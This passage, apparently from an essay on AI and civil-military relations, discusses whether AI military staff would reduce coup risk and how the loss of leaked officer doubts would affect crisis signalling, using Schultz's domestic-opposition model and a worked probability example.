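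AI might also reduce conflict where leaders fear their own armies, because a leader whose AI staff made a coup harder would have less need to start a dispute as a diversion. The risk of a coup might rise at first, because officers could see the change coming and try to prevent it. Brooks expects some officers even in the United States to resist technology that threatens their profession, and compares this to General Matthew Ridgway's political campaign in the 1950s against President Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons. In a country with a history of coups, officers might attempt another one.

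### What would a rival no longer learn?

Generals' doubts also reach foreign governments, which want to know whether a threat is real. The political scientist Quincy Wright, quoted in Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, held the older view that this is a weakness of democracies. He thought public criticism makes other countries doubt a government's willingness to act, while autocracies can hide their divisions.

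Schultz reaches a different conclusion in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998). In his model, a government and an opposition party both state publicly whether they support using force, and the rival state considers both statements. A government that cannot hide opposition has less reason to bluff. When the opposition supports a threat, the rival has good reason to take it seriously.

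Officers might provide a similar signal. Suppose a president makes 100 threats, of which 50 are real and 50 are bluffs. Officers' doubts leak in 40 of the bluffs and 10 of the real threats. A rival that hears no doubts faces a real threat 80 percent of the time, so it gives way. When it hears doubts, the threat is real only 20 percent of the time, so it resists. The 10 real threats it resists lead to war.

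If no doubts ever leak, every threat looks the same to the rival, with a 50 percent chance of being real. A rival that gives way only when the chance is above 60 percent will resist every threat, and all 50 real ones will lead to war. A rival that gives way when the chance is above 40 percent will always do so, and there will be no wars. But the president may then notice that bluffing works. If the president makes 100 bluffs along with the 50 real threats, the chance that any one is real falls to 33 percent, so even this less cautious rival will resist, and the 50 real threats will lead to war.

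Schultz's theory is about parties, and officers' views are harder for a rival to interpret. An opposition party can often win votes by criticizing the government, so its support for a threat is informative. Officers who dislike most limited missions might express doubts about real threats and bluffs alike, so a rival would learn little from those doubts. Leaks can also mislead. Newspapers reported Caine's concerns about attacking Iran only days before the attack, and Iran's leaders could have wrongly concluded from those reports that Trump was bluffing.

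If the generals stopped speaking out, a rival could still watch the movement of ships and aircraft and listen to Congress and the opposition party. If the president used a commercial AI model, the rival might also ask it the same question to guess what the president had been told, though without the secret information available to the president's version.
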